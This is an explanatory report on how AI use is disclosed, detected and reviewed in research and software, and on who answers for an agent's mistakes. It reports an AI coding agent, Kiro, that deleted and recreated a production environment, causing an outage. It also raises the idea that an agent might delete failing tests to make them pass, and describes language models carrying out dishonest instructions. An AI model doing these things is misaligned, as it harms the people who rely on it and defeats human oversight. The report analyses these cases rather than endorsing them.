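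A mandatory question can't be the whole reason computer scientists disclose so much more, since the BMJ Group and the JAMA Network also ask everyone. ICLR encouraged authors to put the statement in its own section, where colleagues would see it. ICLR authors also build these tools, and are presumably less embarrassed to admit using them. ICLR made the section compulsory for its 2027 conference. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of the new statements and found none that reported using no AI. In 61 papers AI had helped with the text at most, in 37 with code, and in another 37 with ideas or analysis that the authors acted on. In 24 it had done research work largely on its own. The remaining paper mentioned AI only as part of its method.

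Some disclosure statements give readers little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR 2026 submissions that did not share authors. It includes every detail that readers want, but it can hardly describe what happened in 95 unrelated projects. Only 23% of the ICLR statements included a declaration that the authors took responsibility for the work, although 71% of the researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed expected one.

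### How researchers estimate hidden AI use

He and Bu's estimate relies on the fact that language models overuse certain words. They took all the adjectives in a group of abstracts and treated their frequencies as a mixture of two known patterns, one from human writing and one from AI writing. If α is the AI share, a word's expected frequency is:

(1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

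The method finds the value of α, the share of abstracts written by AI, that best fits all the adjectives together. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of this month's abstracts, the estimate of α from that word alone is 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

The result is an estimate for the whole group of papers and can't be used to tell whether any one of them used AI. It will be too high if researchers pick up words common in AI text from what they read, or if a field's ordinary prose resembles a model's. It also doesn't separate papers that AI polished from papers that AI wrote. He and Bu checked their results against three other methods, which showed similar trends. But two of those methods also count words typical of AI text, so they would share some of the same errors. Similar trends also don't show that the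 estimated level is right.

A detector, by contrast, classifies each text individually. Evanko and Di Natale describe the cancer association's test of one in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. In 18,467 manuscripts submitted before ChatGPT existed, it wrongly flagged 40 abstracts, or 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections, so the share flagged depends on which part of a paper is tested. The test on old manuscripts measured false positives but not how much AI text the detector misses, so the real share may be higher.

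Other detectors do much worse. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) tested common commercial products and found false positive rates from 0.05% to 68.6% and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. A simple change to the language model made the detectors practically useless. Authors have a reason to try to evade detection. Avi Staiman, who owns an author-services company, writes in the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that his company is receiving a surge of requests to remove the signs of AI from texts.

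Detectors may also find less AI use than authors disclose. Pangram, which makes the detector that NeurIPS used, classed 61% of ICLR 2026 submissions as mostly human-written and 9% as more than half AI-generated, but 64% of the submissions disclosed AI use. Both results can be true because nearly all the disclosures mention editing, and light editing leaves few traces. It is unclear from these results whether the submissions in the 9% were among those that disclosed AI use.

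### Whether journal policies make a difference

About 70% of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. AI-like text increased at similar rates in journals with and without a policy, with no statistically significant difference. He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to restrain AI use, but most of the policies were not written to do that, since they allow AI and require only a disclosure statement.

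A fairer test is whether authors disclose more when a journal requires it. Two thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with policies, roughly the share expected if the policies had no effect. This is weak evidence, because 76 papers is a small number and journals differ in size. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers that seem to violate a policy may have been published before it existed.

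### Disclosure in code

Disclosure rates for code depend heavily on which changes the researchers examine. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific projects written in Python. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests from 2026 carried a disclosure, compared with 4.56% in the median project of the other group. All eight of the other projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the quantum projects do, so asking may help a little. One person can distort these rates. In one project, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, but one maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

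*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) starts from 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had identified as low-quality AI work. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of the pull requests it analysed, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Only 4.1% of contributors protested when maintainers flagged or closed their work. The sample covers only work that maintainers had already judged poor, so contributors who use AI carefully may well be more open about it.

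Some disclosures are missing because the project forbids them. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the rules in the instruction files that many projects keep for coding agents. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid the agent to credit itself there and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, more projects require disclosure (5.7%) than forbid it (1.9%). A researcher who searches only commit messages will therefore miss AI use in some projects whose maintainers know about it.

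Even people who name their AI tools often leave out what the tools did. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared three years of student projects from a course on building interactive devices. Students had to cite any AI they used. In autumn 2025, 66% of active projects named an AI tool in their documentation, but only 42% credited it with a particular piece of work. The 66% may overstate disclosure because some students built language models into their devices, and a search for tool names would also find those.

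### When people think disclosure is necessary

Staiman, who has trained researchers across Europe, often asks them why they don't report AI use. The main reason they give is fear that someone will hold it against them. They also find the rules vague and time-consuming, and some know that nobody checks. One early-career researcher doesn't report AI use for tasks he could have done himself.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 participants short descriptions of reading or writing situations and asked whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI. Participants considered disclosure less necessary when the writer could have managed without the AI, and more necessary when much of the AI's text went straight into the final version. The amount of effort the writer had made had no significant effect.

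Readers wanted disclosure more than writers did. When the writer hadn't deliberately steered the AI, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less necessary. A rule that lets writers decide whether to disclose will therefore tend to fail in some of the cases that matter most to readers.

Mohapatra and Pruthi found a similar mismatch among computer scientists. Their 109 respondents rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing new hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96, and polishing text lower still. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision. Yet 96.5% of ICLR's disclosure statements mentioned editing, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Authors surely polish text with AI far more often than they generate data with it, so this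 doesn't prove that they hide the important uses. But it does mean that readers learn little from "we used AI" unless the statement names the task.

### Experiments on the cost of disclosure

Fear of disclosing AI use has some basis. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which are summarised in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In every experiment, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. The experiments covered professors, analysts, supervisors and investment funds, and tasks from data analysis to art. Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also fell among people who liked technology, though by less. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

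*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that software engineers who believed a colleague had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average. According to Machine Learning Times, 1,026 engineers at one company evaluated the same Python code, supposedly written by a colleague. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Gai told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that using AI did not change a male engineer's rating but significantly lowered a female engineer's, although reviewers rated the quality of the work equally.

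Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, found no such penalty at Microsoft. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described the author as junior or senior and, in a line of the commit message, stated whether the author had used AI. The AI line changed the author's competence rating by 0.07 standard deviations, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data also rule out a penalty as large as the 0.31 standard deviations that Gai's team measured. Reviewers did, however, rate the same code as less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it.

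The null result has limits. Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the AI line, and anyone who missed it could not have penalised the code for it. Some clearly had noticed, since participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. The study left the code author's gender unclear, so it couldn't test whether women are penalised more for disclosure. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

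AI models now review papers, and Leysen and colleagues tested how disclosing AI use affects the ratings that six of them give. They took 150 real ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the AI statement, using versions that ranged from no AI use to a paper written entirely by AI. The models produced 23,652 reviews. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any model's ratings. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, even though it added that the authors had reviewed each step. The largest drop for that statement was 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 10, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything.

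Leysen and colleagues tested what such a drop means for authors by simulating a conference at which one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4% are accepted. They then added a disclosure of the agent's work to one accepted paper at a time. With the models that showed a significant penalty, disclosure caused another 8 to 18% of accepted papers to be rejected, beyond those that would have been rejected anyway because the models' ratings are inconsistent.

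### Why the results differ

Familiarity with AI explains much of the difference between the two studies of engineers. Butler and colleagues report that only 41% of engineers at the other company, a large Chinese technology firm, had adopted AI. Reviewers there who didn't use AI marked colleagues down by 0.46 standard deviations, while those who did marked them down by a negligible 0.02. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, so the result there is what one would expect from the AI users at the Chinese firm. However, engineers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so users and non-users may differ in other ways, such as age or confidence. Schilke and Reimann also found that enthusiasts still trust people who disclose AI use a little less, which suggests that familiarity may not remove the penalty everywhere.

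The experiments also measured different things. Trust in a professor or an investment fund is a judgement about character and effort, which the AI's involvement might reasonably affect, whereas an engineer looking at code can judge the code itself. The disclosures also described different amounts of help, since the AI at Microsoft was a tool that a person used, while the agent in Leysen and colleagues' statement had run experiments itself.

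If agents make more undetected mistakes than people do, the AI reviewers had a reason to doubt experiments run by an agent, and their reaction may not be prejudice. Leysen and colleagues answer that a doubtful reviewer should examine the evidence, code and data, and that these models lowered their ratings without checking anything. That is a fair objection, though human reviewers rarely have time to check the code either. The study used only one wording for each level of AI use, and its agent statement is blunter than most real ones, which tend to say that AI "assisted". Nobody seems to have tested human reviewers in the same way.

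### When concealment pays

Suppose Dana Whitlock's paper on hospital patients, whose analysis an agent wrote, is good enough for a conference to accept. If she discloses the agent's part, she runs an 8% risk of losing her place, the lowest figure in Leysen and colleagues' simulation. If she conceals it, the organisers will accept the paper unless they find out, in which case they will certainly reject it. Concealment therefore gives her a better chance of acceptance whenever the chance of detection is below 8%. With the highest figure in the simulation, that threshold rises to 18%.

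A heavier punishment lowers the threshold. If being caught also means losing future publications worth *S* papers like this one, concealment benefits her only when *q* is below 8% ÷ (1 + *S*). A ban that prevented three such papers would lower the threshold to 2%.

The calculation omits several considerations that favor disclosure. Whitlock may prefer to be honest, or have a co-author who would object to a false statement. Someone may expose her after publication, when a retraction would harm her more than a rejection. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a truthful statement also protects her, because it is evidence of what she did if a detector later overstates the AI's role. One AI reviewer's penalty may also matter less at a real conference than in the simulation, because a real conference uses several reviewers and a human makes the decision. The penalty's effect would also shrink if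 everyone disclosed, because papers compete for a fixed number of places and an equal penalty on all of them would not change their ranking.

The most important omission is that Whitlock can disclose only part of her AI use. She could write that she used AI to edit the manuscript and help with code. None of the AI reviewers penalised that significantly, and a detector that flagged her prose would only confirm what she had declared. Detectors examine only text, so they can't show who designed the analysis. For this kind of understatement, *q* may be close to zero, so even severe punishment may do little to deter it.

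### Rules that would change the choice

Organisers could prevent reviewers from penalising disclosure by collecting the statement without showing it to them. Leysen and colleagues suggest this for AI reviewers, and Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding statements about language help during review, since they can reveal that authors aren't native English speakers. That concern is realistic, as authors who disclosed AI writing help in *Ophthalmology Science* were less likely to work in English-speaking countries. But knowing that an agent ran the experiments could help a careful human reviewer decide where to look for errors. An editor could keep some of that benefit by releasing the statement after reviewers have submitted their ratings and asking one of them to check the agent's work.

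Random audits would raise the chance of detection without relying on a detector. If organisers audited a tenth of all papers and always discovered concealment, *q* would be 10%, and Whitlock would do better to disclose. If an audit caught concealment only half the time, the organisers would have to audit more than 16% of papers, or more than 4% if they also imposed the ban worth three papers. Authors would need to keep records for the audit, which for Whitlock's paper would be the agent's logs. NeurIPS took a similar approach for its 2026 position papers, letting authors facing strong but not decisive evidence appeal by supplying a version history from before and after they used AI. The organisers expect such records to become a standard requirement.

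A more specific disclosure form would make it riskier to understate AI use. "We used AI tools" is true of almost any amount of help. But if the form has a box for whether AI implemented the method, and AI implemented Whitlock's, leaving the box blank is a false statement that a co-author or a log could expose. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template of this kind, much like ICLR's sample statement for 2027.

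Some organisers and maintainers punish concealment more than use. The developers of Deno, another program for running JavaScript, don't penalise contributors for using AI, but they warn that they will reject pull requests on "suspicion of undisclosed AI usage" (quoted by Hora and colleagues). This gives contributors a reason to disclose, but developers who act on suspicion will also reject some pull requests made without AI.

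The NeurIPS position track had the same problem in a less obvious form. If authors had declared some AI use, the organisers rejected their paper only if the detector flagged at least 80% of its text. They rejected another 22 papers at a threshold of 50% because the authors had denied using AI or had not declared any. An author who truthfully denied using AI therefore had less protection against a detector's mistake than one who declared using it for minor copy-editing.

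## How much the specifier and the reviewer control the result

Whoever signs a kernel patch or a research paper is responsible for all of it, however little of it they controlled, even if a disclosure shows that an agent did nearly all the work. The engineer who approved the medicine app after four minutes could have stopped the release, but she had almost no chance of finding the fault in how it handled dates. Whether it is fair to hold her fully responsible depends partly on whether she had enough control to carry out her duty.

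### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator often gets the blame for an automated system's accident, even if the operator had little control over what the system did. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the tank from which the operators had to infer it stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

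The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, has more in common with reviewing an agent's work. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's. A coding agent that asks for permission before each step puts its user in a similar position, because once she clicks "approve", the tool has worked as designed and any mistake looks like hers.

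Operators don't always get the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the manufacturer did. Elish notes that the operator couldn't have known the machine had malfunctioned, and that investigators had traced the fault by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one. She expects misplaced blame mostly immediately after a highly publicised accident. Her evidence comes from a few famous cases and concerns press coverage and public opinion, not court judgments, so it doesn't show how often operators take blame that others deserve.

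### Accepting a duty without close control

People do agree to answer for things they barely control. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, and few would call that unfair just because she had no say in how he spent the money. She knew the terms and could have refused. A volunteer who sends a patch to the Linux kernel is in a similar position. The rules are public, nobody has to submit anything, and a contributor who can't follow 2,000 lines of an agent's code can cut the patch to the 50 she understands. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since holding a machine accountable does little for justice.

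This reply works less well for employees. An engineer whose manager expects her to approve thirty changes before lunch hasn't freely accepted much responsibility for them. Even for volunteers, the reply justifies only part of what people mean by "full responsibility". The guarantor owes the money but isn't blamed for the borrower's overspending. Likewise, a signer who accepted the duty has to explain the fault and help correct it, but whether she was careless, which courts judge by their own standards, depends on what she could reasonably have found. So it can be fair to hold a signer fully accountable but only slightly to blame, as long as she was really able to refuse.

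### Measuring the reviewer's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to quantify the human's control. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties assigned to the operator, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual influence on the outcome, and their measure covers only the second.

It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an outcome Z can take several values, each with probability *p*, its entropy is:

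H(Z) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If Y is the machine's output, the human share is:

H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the machine produced. Douer and Meyer write it as H(Z/Y), where the slash means "given", not division. Textbooks usually use a vertical bar instead. In their general formula, Y also includes everything the machine sensed and inferred. Because their model has no other source of noise, the remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The share is 0 if the machine fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine.

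Suppose an agent labels 1,000 code changes as safe or unsafe, 500 of each, and a reviewer reverses 5% of the labels in each group. The final labels are still evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For anyone who knows the agent's label, the final label is the same with probability 0.95 and different with probability 0.05, so:

H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29 bits

The reviewer's share is therefore about 0.29. That seems high for someone who changed one label in twenty, but rare events carry a lot of information. The bigger problem is that the calculation uses only how often the reviewer reverses the agent, and takes no account of whether she was right to. Suppose that the agent got 25 labels wrong in each group:

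| What the reviewer does | Human share | Wrong labels at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses exactly the 50 wrong labels | 0.29 | 0 |
| Reverses 25 labels in each group at random | 0.29 | 95 on average |
| Reverses 25 correct labels in each group | 0.29 | 100 |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 50 |
| Reverses every label | 0 | 950 |
| Tosses a coin for each label | 1 | 500 on average |

Under this measure, the coin-tosser has full causal responsibility. A reviewer who studied every change made by a flawless agent and rightly altered nothing would score zero, as would one who never opened the file. The measure also can't distinguish a reviewer who let a fault through from one who had no fault to find. Thompson's account of responsibility would, because it treats failing to act as a possible cause of harm.

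Douer and Meyer don't offer the number as a grade. When they apply it to a weapon system that classifies possible targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator, they assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is. Such an operator would never reverse labels at random. The flaw becomes serious if an employer calculates shares from records of what real reviewers did, particularly if the reviewers know about the calculation and can raise their scores by meddling.

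In the weapon example, the operator always has the final word, but the human share depends mostly on how well the operator can tell real targets from lookalikes compared with the machine. If the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator, the human share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. This happens because a sensible operator defers to a better-informed machine, and someone who nearly always defers hardly affects the outcome. The share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has reason to rely on the machine less. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since a person may have complete authority but very little influence over the outcome.

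Their calculation leaves out review time, so it gives the same share to a reviewer who has four minutes as to one who has a week. It also leaves out the specifier's influence. A product manager who tells an agent what to build affects the outcome through the agent's output, but the formula counts all influence through that output as the machine's. At best, the number measures the reviewer's influence, so a low number doesn't rule out human control.

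### How people review agent-written code

Reviewers report that they are stricter with code from an agent. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Nearly 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

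They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes and more on their own reasoning. For these changes, 55.2% considered it sufficient to have reasoned through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. This is sensible, because an agent that misunderstood the task may have written tests with the same misunderstanding. But it means reviewers have to think more when they also have more to review.

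Those answers describe what people believe they do. Experiments that Rahman and colleagues summarise are less reassuring. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a study of 28 people, Tang and colleagues found that telling participants a language model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved some results. However, the sample was small, and the participants were repairing the code, not deciding whether to approve it.

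Singh's result is the most relevant to control. A reviewer who distrusts an agent may still pass its mistakes if she can't follow the code, so giving reviewers simpler changes will probably help more than asking them to be more careful.

Studies of real projects suggest that human attention is uneven. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that appears to use the same survey, describes several of them. Zhong and colleagues found in 278,790 review conversations that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, which could reflect greater care, worse code or both. Haider and Zimmermann read 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-written pull requests and found that, besides errors, reviewers often raised problems with documentation, structure, style, tests and security.

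Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. Automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that did take place, and the humans involved were often steering the agent instead of checking its code independently. Steering gives a person more influence over the design, and engineering boards require something like it before an engineer seals a design. But if the person who steered is also the only one who looked at the code, nobody independent has checked it.

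Rahman and colleagues found that the practitioners in the survey did not want to reject AI-written work outright. They were willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence beyond automatic tests, and had a responsive contributor who would maintain the code after the project accepted it. If nobody supplies these things, the reviewer has to, which the researchers call "reviewability debt". When AI had written a change, 29.3% of respondents considered uncertainty about who owned it a reason to pause, compared with 14.6% when a person had written it.

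### The 19,000-line change to Node.js

Node.js is open-source software for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and many websites depend on it. Over Christmas 2025 Matteo Collina, a member of its Technical Steering Committee, used Claude Code to build a virtual file system, which lets programs load files from memory as if they were on disk. His blog, Adventures in Nodeland, puts the resulting pull request at almost 19,000 lines in about 80 files. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) gives 100 files, and heise online's *Should AI implement core features in critical software?* gives more than 21,000 lines.

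By his own account, Collina designed the architecture and the programming interface, while the AI handled repetitive work such as implementing each file operation, setting up tests and writing documentation. He disclosed this from the beginning, and says he checked every line and couldn't have done the work as a holiday side project without AI.

Opponents started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, asking the committee to vote against AI-assisted development and to refuse AI-generated rewrites of the software's internals. They also demand that reviewers be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a subscription to an AI service. This is a weak objection to a particular change, since reviewers can read and test code without regenerating it, and nobody can reproduce how a human wrote a program either. The stronger objection is the amount of code to read. At 300 lines an hour,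 a reviewer would need more than 60 hours to read 19,000 lines once.

Collina was about as well placed as anyone to answer for an agent's code, because he knew the software, made the main design decisions himself and could explain them. His colleagues had only the finished change and his word that he had read it. If they approved it after sampling a few files, they would mostly be trusting Collina. That may be reasonable, and projects have always given trusted contributors more latitude, but it isn't a second independent check. Splitting the work into a series of smaller changes would have given the other reviewers more control, because they could have objected to the design before 19,000 lines depended on it.

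The dispute soon spread beyond one pull request. Node.js held a session on AI contributions at its 2026 summit in London, where a speaker presented the background and a legal opinion from the OpenJS Foundation, the project's parent organisation.

### What a vague instruction leaves to the agent

Collina specified the design in detail, but many specifiers state only a goal and let the agent decide how to reach it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on how the form of an instruction affects honesty.

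In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for it, such as which number to report for each roll, and 12 to 16% were honest when they set a general goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

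A person who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money as one who writes a dishonest rule ("if I roll a two, report a six"), but doesn't have to put the lie into words. In experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest written instructions far more often than human agents did. Of the safeguards tested, an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task worked best.

A die-rolling game for small sums is very different from software development, and participants who chose profit presumably understood what would follow. Most people who write vague specifications do so innocently. The product manager who asked for a medicine reminder didn't think about travel. But a manager can exploit the same ambiguity by telling an agent to "get the tests passing by Friday" and not asking how. The agent might repair the program or delete the failing tests.

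In either case the specifier had more control than the finished code suggests. A manager can't foresee every method an agent might choose, but can forbid the obvious bad ones and ask the agent to report what it did. Anyone who later has to divide the blame may find the original instructions more useful than the reviewer's approval, because the instructions record what the specifier asked for and left open.

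### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In December 2025, one service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, stopped working while engineers were using Kiro, the company's own coding agent. Customers use the service, Cost Explorer, to track their spending. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about who or what was to blame.

Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* relays the employees' account, which first appeared in the Financial Times. Engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and its response was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. The employees said the company treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gives them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not have to get it. One senior employee called the outages small "but entirely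 foreseeable".

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions the engineer was working under). It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual action, that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The employees also spoke of a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

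The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. An agent can choose a destructive action and be able to carry it out because somebody gave it too much access. Amazon has a point that access controls exist to contain mistakes whatever their source. But "user error" is a strange name for the problem Amazon describes. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them, and deciding who gets which permissions is largely the employer's job. Calling it the user's error blames the person nearest to the agent, much as in Elish's examples. The engineer may not have been entirely free to decide whether to use an agent either, since Techzine reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and monitored whether they did.

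Amazon's remedy also suggests that the organisation had control over what went wrong. It confirmed introducing mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule was about access for agents. A second reviewer could help a lot here, because "Delete and recreate the environment" is a short proposal with obvious risks, and a colleague could reject it in seconds without reading any code, though they would have far less control over a 19,000-line change.

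In March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeated the report along with Amazon's denial that any such requirement existed. Amazon also said that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that only one had involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

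Internal documents complicate that account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the failures. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. The executive in charge also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop.

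Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that for 90 days, that friction meant engineers working on about 335 critical retail systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon's denial can still be accurate, because these requirements reportedly covered critical changes in general, not just those made with AI. Like curl's rules for contributors, they would then work without anyone having to admit to using AI.

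## Liability for harm when work is delegated to AI

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error". That explanation would not have helped the company much if a customer had sued it for carelessness, because employers normally have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work. Courts' long-standing rules about who pays when one person does a job for another assume that whoever did the job can be careless and has to answer for it in court. A coding agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and courts have to decide which of these rules fits the people and companies involved.

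### What the patient would have to prove

The patient in the medicine-reminder example took a second dose because the app mixed up Paris time and New York time. Suppose she falls ill and sues the company in a California court that applies California law. Unless she has a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness, she must prove negligence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, lists the usual elements: the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and the breach caused the claimant's injury.

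The duty is easy to establish, since anyone who sells a medicine reminder can foresee that wrong reminders may hurt people. Breach depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, so it doesn't matter whether the engineer did her best. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

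Courts rarely calculate this, but invented figures show why it matters which precaution the patient says was skipped. Suppose a fault in how the app handles travel can be expected to cause $100,000 in injuries. Changing the time zone on a test phone and using the app for a day costs $800 and would almost certainly reveal the fault. Reading all the agent's code costs $6,000 and has a one in ten chance of revealing it, so reading can be expected to prevent $10,000 in injuries. Skipping either precaution was careless by Hand's test, because each costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

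But the patient also has to show that the carelessness probably caused her injury. An engineer who read every line would probably have missed the fault, so a claim based on the four-minute approval would fail, while one based on the missing test would succeed. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and a double dose plainly was.

If the second tablet had no effect, she has no claim. If it made her ill but she could easily have counted her tablets, the court can reduce her compensation. Most faulty software costs people only money, and courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence claims, so those disputes usually depend on the customer's contract.

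### When people delegate to people

If an employee had carelessly written the faulty code, the company would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised him perfectly. This is vicarious liability, and it covers what employees do within the scope of their jobs. The employee is personally liable too, but claimants usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) takes its test for who counts as an employee from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law. Under this test, the employer must have the right to control how the worker does the job, even if it rarely uses it.

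An outside developer who decides how to do the work is usually an independent contractor. Whoever hires a contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's carelessness, so the patient would have to sue the developer. The company could still be liable for its own carelessness if it chose a developer with no relevant experience or ignored signs of bad work.

Someone who hires a contractor remains responsible for some duties, even if the contractor seemed competent. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a garage had overhauled them badly. She had no reason to suspect a problem, but the California Supreme Court held her liable for the collision, because a car owner cannot delegate the duty to keep the brakes in order.

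### The agent as a tool

The simplest way to fit AI into these rules is to deny that anyone delegates to it. The Assembly committee called AI systems "tools used by human beings that affect other human beings". A court that agreed would ask only whether the people took reasonable care. The product manager was careless if a reasonable one would have thought of travel, and the engineer was careless if a reasonable one would have refused to approve the code so quickly. The company would be liable for the carelessness of either, and for its own if it gave the engineer more code than anyone could read.

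*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) fits this view. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) recounts, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada required passengers to apply before the flight, and it refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including fees.

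The tribunal summarized Air Canada's argument as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase news reports often attribute to the airline itself. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that misstates its owner's policy is an easy case, since the airline could have looked up the right answer.

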